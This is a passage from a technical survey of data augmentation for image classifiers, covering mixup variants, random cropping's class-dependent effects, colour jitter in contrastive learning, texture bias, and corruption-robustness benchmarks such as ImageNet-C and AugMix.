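Engineers can also use confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, by flagging any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. If mixup lowers a network's confidence by the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar images, the engineer can lower the threshold by that amount, and the detector will work exactly as well as before. Detection improves only if confidence falls more on unfamiliar images, and it gets worse if confidence falls more on familiar ones. The mixup loss doesn't determine which will happen, because it only includes blends of familiar images.

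Most new images don't lie on a segment between two training images. About 1.25 billion segments join the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but each is a one-dimensional line in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Mixup can affect the network's outputs elsewhere only because they aren't independent of its outputs on the segments. Zhang and colleagues hoped that the network's linear behaviour would reduce erratic predictions outside the training examples, but left open whether a similar method could control a model's behaviour far from the data.

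The paper's tests with adversarial examples show how well training on the segments between images protects a network against small changes to an image. The attacker changes each pixel very slightly, in whichever direction increases the loss most. Against a simple one-step attack on ImageNet, mixup reduced the error from 90.7% to 75.2%. Against a ten-step attack, it reduced the error only from 99.9% to 99.6%. When the attacker had to design the ten-step attack on a different network, mixup reduced the error much more, from 57.3% to 40.9%. Mixup smooths the loss in the directions of other training images, but an attacker with full access to the network can search for a direction in which the loss is still steep.

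Mixup's lower confidence between classes doesn't ensure low confidence far from the data. ReLU networks become nearly linear along any outward direction, as Xu and colleagues showed, so the gap between the scores of the top two classes usually keeps growing, and the predicted probability of the top class approaches 100%. Mixup creates no training examples that far out to counteract this, because every blend is closer to the centre of the data than the more distant of its two originals.

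### Changing what the software blends

Several variants of mixup change the vicinity. Local mixup restricts the pairs, for example to near neighbours. In the three-point example, blending only adjacent points would solve the problem, because the software would never combine 0 with 2. Shorter segments also make the labels more accurate. However, local mixup regularises less and covers less of the gaps between distant examples. When Zhang and colleagues blended only near neighbours on CIFAR-10, they lost most of the benefit. An engineer concerned about differences between domains can also choose pairs by their source, such as images from different hospitals.

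Another variant, manifold mixup, blends features inside the network instead of pixels. The early layers process two images separately, and the remaining layers process an average of the results. The segments between examples are then straight in the space of learned features, and a point on them may not correspond to any possible image. If the early layers have learned to represent gradual changes, such as a turning head, as roughly straight paths, it is more plausible that labels change linearly there than among pixels. However, the early layers receive only real images, so the method doesn't directly constrain how they treat other inputs.

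Early evidence for blending in hidden layers was mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, blending before the first block of layers gave an error of 4.44%, close to the 4.24% of ordinary mixup. Blending before the fourth block gave 5.43%, worse than not blending at all. When Guo and colleagues tried their adaptive method just before the output layer, the error rose from 3.52% to 4.94%. They suspect that blends are harder to tell from real examples there, making safe weights difficult to find. Both studies kept the blending layer fixed throughout each training run.

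*Mixup Regularization*, from 2025, moves the blend to the end of the process. In its version, ProbMix, the network makes a separate prediction for each of the two inputs, and the software combines the predicted distributions:

$$p(y) \propto p(y \mid x_i)^{\lambda}\; p(y \mid x_j)^{1-\lambda}$$

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.2 for another, and λ is 0.5. The combined values are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 for "cat" and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283 for "not cat", which become 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling to add up to 1. Training then compares these probabilities with the mixed label. For classification, this is the same as blending the network's final scores before turning them into probabilities.

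ProbMix can blend predictions that are whole distributions, such as a range of likely values for tomorrow's temperature. *Mixup Regularization* reports calibration as good as or better than that of other mixup methods on tables and time series. ProbMix also removes the assumption about what lies between two inputs, because the network never receives a blended input. The loss restricts the network's predictions at the training examples, and the network's behaviour between those examples depends on how it connects them. Another version combines distributions at a hidden layer, so the later layers do process blends.

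## Crops and colour changes: assumptions that fail for some classes and tasks

Unlike mixup, which adjusts the label to match the altered image, cropping leaves the label unchanged and assumes the remaining part of the image still shows the labelled object. This assumption is safer for some classes than for others. Changing an image's colours carries a similar risk, especially when a network trains without labels and nothing in its training shows that colour matters.

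### How random resized cropping works

Most image classifiers train on random resized crops. For a photograph *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, the usual procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a scale *s* between 0.08 and 1, with every value equally likely. This is the share of the photograph's area that the crop will keep.
2. Draw an aspect ratio *r* between 3/4 and 4/3.
3. Cut out a rectangle measuring √(*sHWr*) by √(*sHW*/*r*) pixels at a random position.
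4. Resize the rectangle to a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels.

In a photograph of 500 by 400 pixels, the smallest square crop is about 126 pixels wide. After resizing, its contents cover 12.5 times the area they would in the full photograph.

Cropping assumes that every crop still shows what the label names. Suppose a photograph of a graduate standing on a lawn in a cap and gown is labelled "mortarboard", the ImageNet class for the flat cap. A crop of the graduate's head fits the label, but a crop of the lawn shows no labelled object. A crop of the chest shows an academic gown, which is a different ImageNet class, yet training still pushes the network to answer "mortarboard".

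The object's position matters as well as its size. A randomly placed crop half as wide and half as high as the photograph always includes its centre, but includes a point one tenth of the way in from the left and top edges only 4% of the time. Cropping is therefore safest when the object is large and in the middle of the frame.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated the effects of position and size by training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different parts of the random resized crop. Accuracy was 63.5% without augmentation and 70.1% with the full crop. Shifting each image by up to 30% alone gave 69.1%, so most of the gain came from varying the position. Azulay and Weiss found that convolutional networks, which are supposed to handle shifts already, do so imperfectly.

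Bouchacourt and colleagues also made small crops more frequent while keeping the range of scales the same, so that the average crop kept about 16% of the picture instead of 54%. Accuracy fell to 63.7%, almost as low as with no augmentation. They attribute the drop to objects appearing much larger in training than in testing. But such small crops must also miss the labelled object more often, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

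### Higher average accuracy, lower accuracy on some classes

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with minimum crop sizes ranging from 100% of the photograph down to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose as they allowed smaller crops, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. An engineer who chose the crop size by average accuracy would not notice these losses.

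Few classes lost this much. For 4.5% of the 1,000 classes, a statistical test rejected, at the 95% confidence level, the hypothesis that cropping had improved accuracy. The share was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The harm therefore depends on the architecture as well as the crops.

Bouchacourt and colleagues compared each of five networks trained with random resized crops with each of five trained without them, making 25 comparisons. On average, 12.3% of classes had lower accuracy with the crops. The "cassette player" class did worse in all 25 comparisons and lost 22 points on average. Some of the 12.3% must be chance variation between training runs, because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 photographs per class and one extra mistake lowers a class's accuracy by two points. Only 17 classes did worse in more than 70% of the comparisons.

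Balestriero and colleagues' explanation is that the same crop can preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. They gave cropped images to six networks already trained on ImageNet. On average, the networks began to fail when a crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. If every scale from 8% to 100% is equally likely, about 24% of training crops are that small. But the networks still recognised some classes from 8% of the picture, while for others accuracy began to fall at about 50%. The pattern was much the same across all six networks and for two other augmentations, colour jitter and CutOut, which blanks out part of the image. This test measures what networks can recognise, which may be less than what the crop shows.

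They also proved that if an augmentation changes the correct label of some copies, a model that fits every copy perfectly must be wrong on those copies, because it has learned the wrong label for them. One example is a network that answers "mortarboard" for the crop of the gown. The theorem doesn't establish how often the error will spread to the complete photographs used to measure accuracy.

Lost labels can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay also affects classes unequally, even though it doesn't alter the images. For 30.3% of classes, the same test rejected the hypothesis that weight decay had improved a ResNet-50's accuracy. Any method that restricts a network may favour solutions that suit some classes better than others. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) later extended the finding to augmentations that combine images.

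The harm can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, kept their features fixed, and trained a final linear classifier on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes. For one of those classes, accuracy was 70% if the original network had been trained without random crops and 30% if it had been trained with them. This class was selected as an extreme case, but it shows that an engineer who downloads a trained network may also inherit the effects of its augmentations.

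In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) found large differences between classes in smaller datasets too. On Fashion-MNIST, they cropped every training image by a fixed percentage of its height and width, at a random position, and enlarged the result to the original size. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when they removed 36% of the height and width. Accuracy on coats fell from 86% with 10% removed to nearly zero with 43% removed. A piece of a sandal is more distinctive than a piece of a coat, which can easily look like part of a shirt. At the stronger settings, the networks were never trained on a complete image, so part of the drop may come from the mismatch with the uncropped test images.

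### Real errors and faults in the labels

Measured accuracy can drop without the network getting worse. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if the photograph shows objects from several classes or if two classes mean almost the same thing. For example, it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a network that switches from one to the other loses accuracy without making a meaningful mistake.

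Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment and scored the results against both the original labels and a newer set in which human annotators had listed every plausible label for each photograph. For the 50 classes that cropping hurt most, strong crops reduced accuracy by 5 points under the original labels but only 1 point under the newer ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points.

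The drop in accuracy on barn spiders, one of the most striking cases in the earlier work, turned out to be mainly a labelling problem. As the crops became stronger, accuracy fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the newer labels it was highest with the strongest crops.

To understand the remaining losses, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which wrong answers became more common. Bouchacourt and colleagues had compared the names of the harmed classes and found no pattern, but one appears when each harmed class is paired with the class the network confuses it with. The table covers the most affected classes, except animals, whose labels are especially unreliable.

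| Type of confusion | Share of confusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly identical classes | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Confusions between nearly identical classes are mostly faults in the labels. Classifying a bath towel as a pillow is a real error, and classifying a frying pan as a wok usually is too. Confusions between objects that often appear together can be either label faults or real errors. For example, "mortarboard" is a reasonable prediction for a photograph that shows both a cap and a gown, but it is wrong if only the gown is visible.

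Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the confusions to overlapping vicinities. Strong crops of a car can look like ordinary photographs of a wheel but carry the label "car", so the network starts classifying real photographs of wheels as "car". The prediction that minimises vicinal risk for an image depends on how much weight each label has at that image. If 1,000 crops that show only a gown come from photographs labelled "academic gown" and 600 come from photographs labelled "mortarboard", the best prediction gives "academic gown" a probability of 62.5%. A class with fewer training photographs starts with less weight. ImageNet has 104 such classes, and 21% of them were among the most affected.

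The extra errors on gowns probably come from crops that show a gown but keep the label "mortarboard". With strong cropping, the share of gown photographs that the network called "mortarboard" rose by 18 percentage points, while the opposite mistake became less common. Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate the problem with a crop of a cap from a photograph labelled "academic gown", but such crops would push the network towards answering "academic gown". Crops of gowns labelled "mortarboard" fit the measured change better, and they should be more common because a gown usually fills more of the picture than a cap.

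### Choosing which classes to crop less

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harms, accuracy on those classes still fell as the crops of the other classes became stronger. They concluded that augmenting most of the data gives the network a general bias that affects every class.

Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that crops of cars make the network answer "car" for wheels. If so, the engineer needs to crop the cars less. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped would not remove the misleading crops of cars, and it may make them more influential, because fewer close-ups of wheels would then carry the correct label.

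They therefore looked for classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as the crops became stronger. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that minimised the total of other images wrongly assigned to the class and images of the class that the network failed to recognise. All other classes kept the standard crops. The table gives accuracy under the original labels.

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
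|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crops, minimum 8% of the image | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Milder crops for every class, minimum 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 classes often given as wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjustment recovered almost half of the accuracy that the harmed classes would gain if milder crops were used for all classes, and it lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. A similar adjustment to just 10 classes raised a vision transformer's accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. When harm and accuracy were both measured with the newer labels, ResNet-50 gained about 1.5 points on the most harmed classes, so the adjustment does more than change which of several equivalent names the network outputs.

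The method requires an engineer to train networks at several crop strengths to find out which classes to adjust. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the strengths using mistakes on the same validation photographs that they used to report the results, so the gain on new photographs may be smaller. Adjusting the crops in a short extra round of training at the end did not help. Other work has tried to adapt training automatically, including *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), which reports smaller differences between classes on five datasets.

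### Colour changes when there are no labels

Colour jitter randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Using it assumes that these properties don't affect the label, which is reasonable for recognising cars but less so for telling ripe fruit from unripe. When Kirichenko and colleagues added mild colour jitter to strong crops, average accuracy rose by 0.1 points, but a significant number of classes did worse. Many of the new confusions were between classes that differ in colour or texture. Earlier work by Hermann and colleagues found that smaller crops made networks rely more on texture.

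In ordinary training, the labels limit how much information a network can ignore. If colour helps to separate two classes and jitter leaves some of it intact, the network can lower its loss by using colour. Contrastive learning lacks this limit because it uses no labels. It trains a network to give similar representations, which are lists of numbers, to two altered copies of the same image. An engineer can then train a simple classifier on these representations with relatively few labelled examples.

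A common loss for this is InfoNCE. Suppose a batch has *N* images, and the network turns the two copies of image *i* into the vectors *z<sub>i</sub>* and *z<sub>i</sub>*′, each of length 1. The loss for image *i* is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{z_i\cdot z_k'/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low if *z<sub>i</sub>* is close to the vector for the other copy of the same image and far from the vectors for other images. Anything that helps to match the two copies is useful, and anything that differs randomly between them gets in the way.

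Suppose a network trains on photographs of flowers, and two of them are identical except that one flower is red and the other yellow. If the colour jitter can turn any hue into any other, both photographs produce the same set of copies. A network that gives all copies of a photograph the same representation must then represent both flowers identically. A classifier using only that representation can't tell the two flowers apart by colour, however many labelled examples it has.

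Leaving out colour jitter creates the opposite problem, because two crops of one photograph often have similar colours, and the network may match them by colour alone and learn little about shape. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which removing every augmentation except resized crops lowered the ImageNet accuracy of SimCLR by 27.6 points and BYOL by 13.1. Discarding colour can therefore make a representation better for recognising objects but useless for other tasks.

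In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) treat each image as generated from hidden variables. They divide these into content, which augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change. They prove that, with unlimited data, minimising an InfoNCE-type loss produces a representation that contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof assumes that the hidden variables can be recovered from the image, that the augmentations change every style variable at least some of the time, and that the representation has the same number of dimensions as the content.

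In this theorem, the augmentations define what counts as content. A flower's hue is style if the engineer uses hue jitter and content otherwise, regardless of what the later task requires. The theorem fits crops less well. One crop of the graduate may show only the cap and another only the lawn, so the two may share nothing but the lighting. Eastwood and colleagues later proposed a way to separate style from content without discarding the style, so that the representation could serve both tasks that need style and tasks that don't.

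### What the augmentations leave undecided

Even if the augmentations preserve the right information, the loss may not arrange it in a useful way. Suppose there are two photographs of cats and two of trucks, and no altered copy of one photograph resembles a copy of another. The network represents each photograph as a point on a circle, and the four points are evenly spaced. A straight line can separate the cats from the trucks if the order around the circle is cat, cat, truck, truck, but not if it is cat, truck, cat, truck. The InfoNCE loss is the same for both orders, about 0.63 with τ = 1, because every photograph has two others at a right angle to it and one directly opposite.

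Saunshi and colleagues (2022) point to this kind of gap in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. They argue that augmentations and a low loss can't fully explain why contrastive learning works, and that an explanation must include the network's inductive bias. A convolutional network, for example, may place the two cats together because their ears and fur produce similar responses in its filters. They showed how to include such a bias in guarantees for linear representations, but left deeper networks as an open problem.

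Overlap between vicinities can help here, even though it caused problems for gowns and wheels. If crops of two different cats show nearly identical patches of fur, placing the cats close together lowers the loss. The architecture matters most where there are few such overlaps.

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extended the theory to networks with limited capacity. Such a network can't represent every way of grouping the data, so it recovers groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that when the pairs of training examples aren't diverse enough, the contrastive loss fails to determine the geometry of the hidden variables. In its experiments, more data did not solve the problem unless the network's structure also restricted the possible solutions.

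### Fewer augmentations with more data

Moutakanni and colleagues tested whether large datasets make elaborate augmentations unnecessary. They used DINOv2, a method from Meta in which a "student" network learns to match a "teacher" network's output on a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Like methods that use InfoNCE, DINOv2 trains a network to give similar representations to different views of an image, though it uses a different loss.

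The experiments compared four sets of augmentations. The original set combined random resized crops with colour jitter, blur, flips and other changes, chosen separately for each view. The "shared" set applied the same colour changes and other alterations to every view of an image. This still makes the training images more varied, but it doesn't require the network to ignore the changes, because they no longer differ between views. The other two sets used only crops, one with random resizing and one without. All four also hid random patches of the image from the student, as DINOv2 normally does.

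The gap in ImageNet accuracy between the original and shared sets was 1.3 points after training on ImageNet, which has over a million images. It shrank to 1.0 points with a larger version of ImageNet and 0.4 points with a collection of 142 million images. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by adding variety to the training data, and less by forcing the network to ignore particular changes. On the smallest dataset, using only resized crops did much more harm than using shared changes, which supports this view.

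The table shows how well simple classifiers performed on the learned representations. The results in the ImageNet column come from networks trained on the 142 million images, and the other results come from networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

| Augmentations | ImageNet | Logos | Traffic signs | Fire risk in satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 84.4% | 80.1% | 80.3% | 59.0% |
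| Shared changes | 84.0% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 60.8% |
| Crops with random resizing | 83.5% | 80.8% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| Crops without random resizing | 83.4% | 76.9% | 85.1% | 60.9% |

The simplest crops came within one point of the original set on ImageNet and did better on traffic signs, satellite images and three of four collections of chest X-rays. On traffic signs, removing the colour changes while keeping the random resizing lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.3%. Accuracy improved only when the resizing was removed too, so the size of the sign in the image may have mattered more than its colour, even though colour is part of a sign's meaning.

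These results don't contradict the theorem about content and style, because without colour jitter the representation can keep colour, and a later classifier can ignore it if the task is to recognise objects. The network may also learn to ignore some changes from the data alone. Moutakanni and colleagues measured how similar the network's representations were for 16 altered versions of the same image. The average similarity fell only from 0.69 with the original set of augmentations to 0.56 with the simplest crops. Bouchacourt and colleagues had also found that ImageNet classifiers learned most of their invariance from the data, and that augmentation added relatively little.

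Elaborate augmentations still helped when training was short or data was limited. On ImageNet, the original augmentations beat the best crop-only version by 0.6 points for the smaller networks and 1.5 for the largest. The other training settings mattered even more. Training on ImageNet with crops alone gave about 46% accuracy with settings designed for large datasets and 73.5% after retuning. Poor tuning may therefore partly explain some earlier failures without augmentation. The experiments covered only DINOv2, and even the simplest version relied on the assumption that different crops of a photograph should have similar representations.

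## Style changes and image corruptions: robustness to shifts not seen in training

Most crops of a cat photograph still show fur, and colour jitter leaves the fur's pattern in place. A network trained with these augmentations can therefore recognise many cats without using their outline. Ignoring the outline may work on ordinary photographs but fail in snow, behind frosted glass or in a painting, where the texture changes more than the outline.

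### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which of the two cues networks rely on. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They built 1,280 of these images by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the colours and fine patterns of another. The originals came from 16 categories, and the four networks in the test recognised all of them before the mixing. Shape preference is then

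$$B = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

where the two counts are the images classified by shape and by texture. Answers that match neither cue, which were common, drop out of the calculation.

Ten people who saw the images briefly chose the shape in 95.9% of the cases that counted. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group, told to ignore the shape and choose the texture, still often chose the shape.

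Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless as a cue by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting from a collection of nearly 80,000, while keeping its label. This assumes that an object's class depends on its shape, not its surface. They checked the effect with networks that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of restyled ones, even after training on restyled images.

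A ResNet-50 trained only on restyled images chose the shape 81% of the time. The test images were made with a different style-transfer method, so the network hadn't just adapted to the quirks of one program. The table shows its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and a score out of 100 for locating and naming objects in Pascal VOC, another image collection.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
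|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Restyled photographs | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary photographs alone | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Replacing photographs with restyled images greatly reduced the network's accuracy, but adding restyled images to the photographs improved it slightly. Restyled images also made the network better at recognizing images with several distortions it had never seen, including uniform noise and reduced contrast, but worse at recognizing blurred images.

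Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that ordinary augmentations also shift the preference between shape and texture. A ResNet-50 chose shape 28.4% of the time when trained on central crops and 19.5% when trained on random crops. A random crop may cut off most of a cat's outline, but the part that remains still shows fur. The architecture doesn't force networks to prefer texture. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

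They then added augmentations to the random crops one after another. The table includes accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes, which have little texture for a model to use.

| Augmentations, each added to those above | Shape preference | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
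| Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| No crops below 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion alone accounts for most of the gain in accuracy on sketches. After that, shape preference more than doubled, but sketch accuracy rose by less than three points. A network can evidently come to prefer shape over texture without getting much better at recognising shapes.

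### Noise that looks the same to people

An engineer can't restyle or distort images in every way that a camera or the weather might, so it matters whether training on one alteration helps with others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate network on each of several distortions, with discouraging results. Each network beat people on its own distortion, but the one trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, scored close to the chance level of 6% on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true. Both kinds of noise look like grain to a person, and informal comparisons suggested that people cope with them about equally well.

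Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to one they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of two kinds of noise. The networks did well on all eight, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

Transfer between kinds of noise isn't always this poor. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise helped a lot with impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise. One difference is that Geirhos and colleagues turned their images grey and cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which may have led their networks to learn something more specific.

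### A benchmark of corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test for this kind of transfer. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, such as JPEG compression. Researchers may train on other alterations but are supposed to keep these 15 for testing.

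Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E<sub>s,c</sub>* is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7. The measure counts every error on a corrupted image, including those the network would have made on the clean one, so poor accuracy on clean images also worsens a network's score.

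### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known augmentation designed for this benchmark. It varies its alterations because networks tend to memorise a fixed one. Applying many operations in a row can ruin an image, so it uses short sequences and averages the results. It processes each photograph in four steps.

1. It builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of brightness levels, and applies each chain to the photograph.
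2. It averages the three results with random weights.
3. It blends this average with the original photograph in a random proportion.
4. It repeats the first three steps to make a second altered copy.

The network then makes a prediction for each of the three images: *p*₀ for the original, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the copies. The loss is

$$\ell(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2} KL(p_k \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

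where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the consistency loss, is zero when the three predictions agree. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for each copy, and there is only one other class, the sum divided by three is about 0.054. The label *y* applies only to the original photograph. For the copies, the loss favours agreement with the original without specifying an answer.

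Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with the benchmark, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur. They tested the components separately with a Wide ResNet on a version of CIFAR-10 with the same 15 corruptions.

| Training method | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 26.9% |
| One random chain | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
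| Mixed chains | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random variety alone accounts for well over half of the improvement. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding restyled photographs lowered the corruption error further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%. The baseline of 80.6 is higher than the 76.7 above, so scores from different papers are not strictly comparable.

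AugMix also kept confidence closer to accuracy. Averaged over four networks, it reduced calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 23.0% to 8.5%, while Mixup reduced it to 11.4%. On clean images, AugMix reduced the error from 5.7% to 3.6%, but Mixup raised it to 13.9%.

### How close the augmentations come to the test

Leaving an operation out of the augmentations doesn't always keep its effects out of training. AugMix has no blur operation, but it can average a photograph with a shifted copy of itself, which looks like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on images overlaid with altered copies, varied the type of alteration, and tested the networks on motion blur. Shifts and other geometric changes helped a great deal, while colour changes had no effect.

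They proposed that an augmentation protects against a corruption to the extent that some of its altered images resemble the corrupted ones. To measure resemblance, they took a network trained with standard augmentation only and recorded how an alteration *t* changes its last hidden layer, φ, on average over 100 images:

$$f(t) = E_x\left[\varphi(t(x)) - \varphi(x)\right]$$

The distance from an augmentation to a corruption is then the distance from the closest of 100,000 sampled alterations *a* to the corruption's average:

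$$d = \min_a \left\| f(a) - E_c[f(c)] \right\|$$

An average over all the alterations predicts errors badly, although it is a more obvious choice than the minimum. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. A few close examples are enough to keep the error low, probably because networks can memorise rare examples.

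Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible sets of nine basic augmentation operations, including the empty set. They compared each set's distance from each corruption with the network's error on that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly, but distance predicted error poorly for brightness. Adding horizontal shifts brought the augmentation closer to motion blur, and adding solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, brought it closer to impulse noise.

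If augmentations help because they resemble the benchmark's corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that are unlike the benchmark's. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that their measure rated least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network trained with standard augmentation made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at results for any other augmentation. The table gives plain error rates, not rates relative to AlexNet's. AutoAugment is a set of operations chosen by an automatic search, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square part of the image.

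| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Restyled photographs | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |

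Patch Gaussian and AugMix were equally good on the old benchmark, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, such as more training data or a different architecture, did about as well as on the old benchmark or better, so the new corruptions were not simply harder for robust networks.

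The averages also depend on which corruptions are in the set. AugMix reduced the error on "blue sample noise" from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Without blue sample noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost the same average error as standard training.

Blue sample noise is also a problem for the distance measure, which placed it far from the old benchmark even though, as Mintun and colleagues point out, it resembles impulse noise. Every augmentation helped with it. Restyled photographs don't fit the pattern well either, because they look unlike all of the corruptions in both sets. Mintun and colleagues suggest that restyling mainly helps with corruptions of fine detail, which are less common among the new ones. Closeness explains much of the pattern, but other effects, including the frequency effects of noise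 training, also contribute.

Mintun and colleagues liken augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. Several methods use roughly ten basic operations and the benchmark has 15 corruptions, so both sets are tiny by the standards of ordinary machine learning. They recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions for a final test. They also found that adding many unhelpful operations does little harm if a helpful one is present. This favours broad augmentations, because more varied alterations are more likely to include a few that resemble an unforeseen corruption.

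### Drawings, real blur and French shopfronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which further broadens the range of distortions used in training. It passes each photograph through a network that outputs images, such as one designed to sharpen them, and randomly alters that network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some values to zero or reversing their signs. The output shows the same object with distortions that people would be unlikely to think of programming.

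On Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions, DeepAugment had an error of 51.0%, or 48.3% when combined with AugMix. The combination still lowered error by only 9.4 points relative to standard training, compared with 17.1 on ImageNet-C. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the combination improved mean corruption error by over 23 points.

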